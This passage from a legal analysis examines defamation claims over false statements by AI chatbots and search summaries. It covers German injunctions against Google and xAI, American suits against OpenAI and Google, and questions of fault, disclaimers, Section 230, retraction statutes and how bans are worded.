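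It is less clear that a provider has an editor's rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court relied on *Tornillo* in treating social networks' selection of posts for some of their feeds as protected expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company left such decisions to an AI. In 2025, early in a case about a boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If it isn't, *Tornillo* may not protect the provider. A state could also argue that a few companies dominate the market, but the Supreme Court rejected the same argument about newspapers in *Tornillo*.

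European critics raised a different objection when the Council of Europe adopted its recommendation in 2004. The digital rights network EDRi reported the criticism that a human rights group would have to give space on its website to the spokesperson of a military dictatorship, even if nobody could verify the claims. A government might also use a reply on an opposition party's site to deny corruption. Britain and Slovakia reserved the right not to follow the recommendation for online services.

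A chatbot would make this worse, because one government reply could appear under answers to millions of people. The provider should limit replies to individuals and small firms, although German law and the Council of Europe's text also allow larger organisations to reply. A ministry accused of torture can publish a denial through its own website and press office, and the model can cite that denial as it would any other source.

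A minister personally accused of taking a bribe is a harder case. The minister has a press office too, but the accusation is about one person and could end their career. Refusing replies from every office-holder would be unfair to those a newspaper has wrongly accused. It seems better to accept the reply, limit it to 60 words about the bribe, and leave the newspaper's evidence directly above it.

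## Going to court for a correction, a ban or damages

Someone whose complaint, data protection request or reply fails can sue the provider. In Germany, claimants usually ask for a ban on repeating the statement, and organisations won such bans against xAI in 2025 and Google in 2026. American claimants mostly ask for damages, which are harder to win because the claimant generally has to prove that the company was at fault.

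### A bookshop and a scam

When people type the name of the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24 into Google, the search box suggests adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). In January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview, Google's generated summary above the search results. Two versions, six days apart, began with "Yes" and linked the shop to dubious business practices. Between them, they described subscription traps, frequent name changes and bills for services after phone calls that never took place. They also advised readers what to do about the supposed scam.

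According to LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, the source listed first was a law firm's warning about a different company. None of the linked pages connected that company with the publishing house that runs the shop. The false statement conflated the two companies, as Bing conflated the two men called Battle.

A lawyer for the publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that e-mail address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers filled in. By their account, a search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The publishers applied for an interim ban, and the court granted most of what they asked for on 28 May.

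Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine doesn't have to act on a page it lists until someone has told it about an obvious violation. This is because a search engine has no contact with the page's author and can't check the whole web, and people could hardly use the internet without one.

The Munich judges decided that these reasons don't apply to an AI Overview. The overview had its own wording, structure and advice, and contained claims that weren't on any of the linked pages. Google chose to offer it and controls the algorithms behind it. Google can also compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and people don't need the summary to search. The judges therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement. Otherwise the publishers would have had nobody to sue over the many claims that the linked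 websites had never made.

The judges considered whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains. They didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained by e-mail and through the form. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

Where a factual claim would seriously damage a business, Google had to show that it was true. It offered customer reviews, but the judges found that anonymous complaints on review sites were not enough. They classed "engages in scams" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly, but banned it too because it rested on the false link with the other company. Google can in principle rely on free speech, but the judges gave it little weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. Security Management overstates the judgment when it reports that the court denied AI statements free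 speech protection.

### Why a changed answer wasn't enough

By the hearing on 23 April, the overview had changed and now included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm. Google argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition.

The judges disagreed. A German company normally removes the risk of repetition by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the statement, and Google hadn't signed one. Google itself said that its summaries vary, so nobody could be sure that the old accusations wouldn't return. Probability supports the judges, since a few answers without the accusations are little evidence that they won't return.

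The publishers lost on two points. They wanted to ban the claim that they worked with a debt collector, but using one isn't disreputable enough to make Google prove it, and their sworn statement didn't mention it. They also wanted to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. Neither overview contained that claim, so it was at most a conclusion readers might draw. The two publishers must each pay a tenth of the court costs. Anyone preparing a similar case should take each disputed claim from a saved answer and deny it under oath.

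If Google repeats a banned claim, the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach or detain its managers for up to six months. The ban extends beyond Germany because other EU countries recognise such judgments. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. There seems to be no appeal ruling yet, but an interim ban applies in the meantime.

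### Grok and the campaign group

In the other German case, Grok publicly answered a user on X on 6 August 2025 with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on government money. The list included Campact, a political campaign group, with the comment that a high share of its funds came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly.

LG Hamburg (2025) banned the statement on 23 September without a hearing. xAI, the company behind Grok, had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on whether the statement was true, so the court treated it as false. The judges saw no reason to apply different rules to a post written by an AI. Grok describes its statements as based on facts, so users will give them particular weight. xAI had made the statement its own by presenting the post on the account it runs.

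### What carries over to individuals

Both courts relied on a right of organisations that German law derives from the personality right of individuals. An individual's claim is if anything stronger, because it also rests on human dignity. The Munich court's reasoning about whose statement it was and why a changed answer isn't enough would apply equally to an individual such as Jeffery Battle.

Unlike the publishers, an individual can also use data protection law. The Munich judges noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, so a court hearing an individual's case might start with the GDPR's rules on rectification and erasure. How those rules apply to chatbots is still unsettled.

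Who saw the answer also matters. Anyone who searched for the bookshop could see the overview, and anyone on X could read Grok's post. But Arve Hjalmar Holmen read the accusation of murder in his own chat, so he would probably have to show that ChatGPT had output the accusation to someone else or was likely to.

### Four American cases

Mark Walters, a radio host, was the first to get a ruling. In 2023 the editor of a website about guns asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it answered that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The editor doubted the claim, checked it and never published it. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had displayed warnings, and its only known reader hadn't believed the accusation. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless or knew the statement was false, and he admitted that the statement had caused him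 no losses.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further, but only to the stage of gathering evidence. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and a shooting. Google doesn't claim that any of them is true.

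The ruling establishes less than headlines suggest, because at this stage a Delaware court has to accept the claimant's allegations and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Starbuck alleges, for example, that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams let the allegation stand because nobody had yet produced evidence of what the system can track. The alleged admission is a weak basis for a lawsuit, since a chatbot normally has no access to other people's chats and may well have invented the number. Starbuck also mentions two people who asked him about accusations they had read, and their testimony would be much better evidence.

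James Keene is suing Google for defamation over its AI Overviews. He is an author whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, in which a convicted drug dealer agrees to befriend a suspected serial killer in prison for the FBI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 an AI Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that didn't say so. He complained that month, and by his account Google apologised privately and called it an unknown error. He alleges that the claim about a life sentence reappeared in June 2026. The error looks like a mix-up between the informant and the suspect.

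In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's case go ahead. Keene filed a new version in October that added the later statements, and Google has yet to answer it. No court has yet tried any of his allegations.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that allegedly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether Google is liable. If the company can prove those cancellations, it will have two things Walters lacked, readers who believed the statement and a loss that a court can measure.

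### What a complaint proves about fault

A German court can ban a statement even if nobody was at fault. In the United States, public figures must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, while private individuals usually have to prove only carelessness. Both sides in Starbuck's case treat him as a public figure, at least for now, so he has to meet the stricter test, as does Keene.

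The stricter test depends on what particular people at the company knew. At a newspaper, these are usually the reporter and the editor. Nobody at an AI provider reads a model's sentence before the user does, so the provider's staff may first learn from a complaint that the model is making a false claim.

In December 2023 Starbuck told Google on X that Bard, its earlier chatbot, was spreading falsehoods about him. An employee contacted him and later wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He also wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Adams accepted that these letters might support his case, although neither side had shown them to the court.

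The contents of these letters could matter a lot, because Google can't have learned from a letter sent in August about a shooting that its AI first invented in October. Starbuck may therefore have to argue that Google knew its AI kept inventing crimes about him, even if it hadn't been told about each one. Keene is in a better position on this point if he can prove that he reported the claim about a life sentence and that it reappeared a year later.

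Someone who may want to sue should list each false claim in the complaint and attach saved copies of the model's answers. The complaint should go to the company's legal department as well as through its official form, because the company can argue that the people responsible never saw a complaint posted on X. The person then needs to test the model again, because false answers dated after the complaint are the best evidence that the company knew about the problem and did too little.

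If providers faced liability for everything they left up after a complaint, they would be tempted to block whatever anyone complained about, including accurate reports. A provider that investigates, writes down its reasons and keeps its test results can show a court that it took care, even if it reached the wrong decision.

The emphasis on knowledge could also reward a provider that makes it hard to complain. American courts offer some protection against this because they can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as recklessness.

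### Disclaimers as a defence

According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users wouldn't take its AI Overviews as fact because of the accompanying disclaimers. The argument succeeded for OpenAI against Walters, but OpenAI could show which warnings the editor had seen and that he had reacted with suspicion.

Google hasn't yet won a ruling based on its disclaimers. In Starbuck's case, Adams declined to consider disclaimers that weren't in the complaint, because nobody had established their wording or who had seen them. In Keene's case, the judge found that the two sides disagreed on whether a disclaimer had appeared.

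The Munich judges rejected a similar argument from Google's lawyers, who said that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that someone who makes a false statement is responsible for it even if readers could find the truth elsewhere. German courts already treat false headlines this way. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check all its sources.

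The hardest point for providers to answer is that they promote their AI as a quick way to get answers, so they can't easily argue that no reasonable person believes those answers. Context still matters, because a journalist who has just seen ChatGPT fail to open a document has more reason for doubt than someone who glances at a summary above search results. A disclaimer should count for most when it is specific and appears beside the accusation, but a provider that could give such a warning would usually have had reason to leave the accusation out.

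### Whether Section 230 protects providers

Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create.

Whether a model's answer counts as someone else's information is still an open question. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why Section 230 gives AI-generated content no protection. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court let claims against a platform continue on the theory that the platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. But that early ruling doesn't bind other courts. Google didn't rely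 on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case, so she didn't need to decide the question.

Whether the law protects the provider may depend on how the falsehood arose. If a model invents a conviction, the provider can't point to another author. In a conflation, other people wrote the facts but the model combined them. The provider's argument is strongest when the model quotes a false page word for word and links to it, because a search engine does much the same. Under this approach, a court would protect the provider over the invented Binns quotation if its model had only copied the page, but not over the invented murders attributed to Holmen.

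### Laws that reward an early correction

Many American states have retraction statutes, which limit what a claimant can recover if the publisher corrects the error promptly or if the claimant never asked for a correction. In California, someone libelled by a newspaper must demand a correction within 20 days of learning about the statement. If the newspaper then publishes one within three weeks, about as conspicuously as the original, the claimant can recover only provable financial losses. The law also covers broadcasters and online news publications, but a general chatbot is hard to fit into any of these categories, so a provider there that corrects an error within a day might still not qualify for the limit on damages.

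Other statutes are broader. Georgia's statute limits punitive damages, and it applied to Walters because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a model law from 1993 that a few states have adopted in some form, covers all electronic communications. Under it, someone who doesn't ask for a correction within 90 days of learning about the statement can recover only provable economic loss. The same limit applies if the publisher issues a sufficient correction within 45 days of the request.

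That deadline would give a provider enough time for the 28-day decision suggested earlier. It is much harder to say what correction would be sufficient. The model law requires one that is reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience as the false statement. Changing the AI model would not do that, and the notices in the earlier television presenter example reached only 24% of the people who had seen the accusation. A court might find that insufficient, or might accept it as the best anyone could do. Lawmakers could settle this by giving providers credit for stopping the AI model from repeating the statement and notifying everyone they can identify.

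Britain's offer of amends, introduced by the Defamation Act 1996, is open to anyone who has published a defamatory statement, so a provider that counts as a publisher could use it. Before filing a defence, the provider must offer in writing to publish a suitable correction and apology and to pay compensation and costs. If the claimant accepts, the case ends and a judge settles whatever the two sides can't agree on. Judges have reduced compensation by as much as half to reward a quick and generous offer.

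If the claimant refuses the offer, it becomes a complete defence unless the claimant proves that the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and referred to them. This would be difficult to prove for a model's first false answers, because nobody at the provider had seen them, but much easier for answers given after a complaint. Providers therefore have a strong reason to make the offer early and to stop the model from repeating the statement in the meantime.

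The procedure suits people who want a correction more than a trial. Hood, for example, might have got an agreed public statement and his legal costs. But English law gives claimants only a year to sue, and that year may start when a publisher first makes a statement to the public, even if it later repeats much the same words. Someone who discovers that a chatbot has been accusing them for more than a year might therefore need a judge's permission to sue. It isn't clear whether answers in private chats count as statements to the public.

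### Wording a ban

A court can order a newspaper not to repeat a sentence by quoting it in the ban, but a model can produce the same accusation in many different wordings. The Hamburg order quotes Grok's whole list and underlines the banned part. If Grok output the same claim in other words, Campact could still ask for a fine, because German courts generally apply a ban to statements with the same core meaning.

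The Munich order bans eight claims about the publishing house and seven about GeraMond, as they appeared in the attached overviews. Google objected that the order was too vague because it didn't specify which searches it covered. The judges found the attached texts precise enough, and a ban on one search phrase would have been of little use.

There will still be borderline cases. Suppose a court bans the claim that the television presenter committed tax fraud.

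| Later answer | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| The presenter cheated the tax office | Yes, the meaning is the same |
| Tax inspectors are investigating the presenter | Probably not, though it may be just as false |
| A court has banned the claim that the presenter committed tax fraud | No, if the answer makes clear that the claim is false |
| Someone else with that name went to prison for tax fraud | No, if the answer clearly separates the two people |

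The order should state these exceptions. Otherwise the provider may block every answer that mentions the presenter and tax, or block the name entirely. A name filter would comply with the ban, because the provider can choose how to prevent the forbidden statement, but it would be a poor result for a bookshop that wants people to find it.

No provider can guarantee that a model will never repeat a claim. Even if the model repeated the claim about the presenter in only 0.1% of answers, 50,000 questions a month would produce 50 false answers. With a maximum fine of €250,000 for each, the total could in theory reach €12.5 million a month. In practice a court would set a much lower sum, which would go to the state, not the claimant. German courts can fine a company only if it was at fault, so a provider that can show regular tests and a working filter has a reasonable defence. This also gives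 providers a good reason to run the tests.

The two sides could agree on a signed undertaking in which the provider promises to test the model with 3,000 varied questions a month, send the claimant the results, fix any recurrence of the false statement within two days and not block the claimant's name. A German judge deciding on a ban can't easily impose such detailed duties.

American courts traditionally refused to ban libelous statements. Many now allow a ban once a final ruling has found a particular statement false, provided the ban covers only that statement. A model's next answer is more likely to fall outside a narrowly worded ban.

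### What courts can order, and at what cost

| What the person needs | Closest court order | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| An end to the repetition | A ban | Other providers' models can still make the claim |
| Readers who know the truth | A published summary of the judgment in England, or a retraction in Germany | Neither has a settled form for private chats |
| A restored reputation | A judgment that the statement is false | People have to hear about it |
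| Compensation | Damages | Readers may still believe the accusation |

The Defamation Act 2013 lets English courts order a losing defendant to publish a summary of the judgment. If the two sides can't agree on the wording, the judge decides it. The judge can also direct where and when the summary appears. For a chatbot, a sensible direction would be to place the summary beneath every stored copy of the false answer.

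A German interim ban clears someone's name less thoroughly than a full trial would. The Hamburg judges treated the claim about Campact as false because xAI had offered no evidence for it, and the Munich judges did the same with several claims in their case. That is enough to ban a statement, but a sceptic can object that nobody investigated the facts.

The German cases were much faster.

| Case | Starting point | Latest known result | Time |
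|---|---|---|---|
| Campact v. xAI | Grok's post, August 2025 | Ban, September 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Publishers v. Google | Lawyer's letter, February 2026 | Ban, May 2026 | 16 weeks |
| Starbuck v. Google | Lawsuit, October 2025 | Permission to continue, July 2026 | 9 months |
| Keene v. Google | Move to federal court, September 2025 | Permission to continue in part, September 2026 | 12 months |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Lawsuit, June 2023 | Defeat, May 2025 | 23 months |

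In Germany the loser normally pays both sides' costs, and the fees depend on the value the court assigns to the dispute. The Hamburg court valued Campact's case at only €10,000, which keeps the fees fairly low. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, whatever the result. A lawyer may work for a share of the damages, but only if the damages are likely to be large. That favours a company that has lost contracts over a private person when only a few strangers saw the chatbot's false statement.

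Suing can also spread the accusation. Adams's opinion lists all 22 statements about Starbuck in a public document that any chatbot with web search can retrieve and misread. German courts remove names from the judgments they publish, but not always completely. The Munich judgment still contains the bookshop's name, next to the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam).
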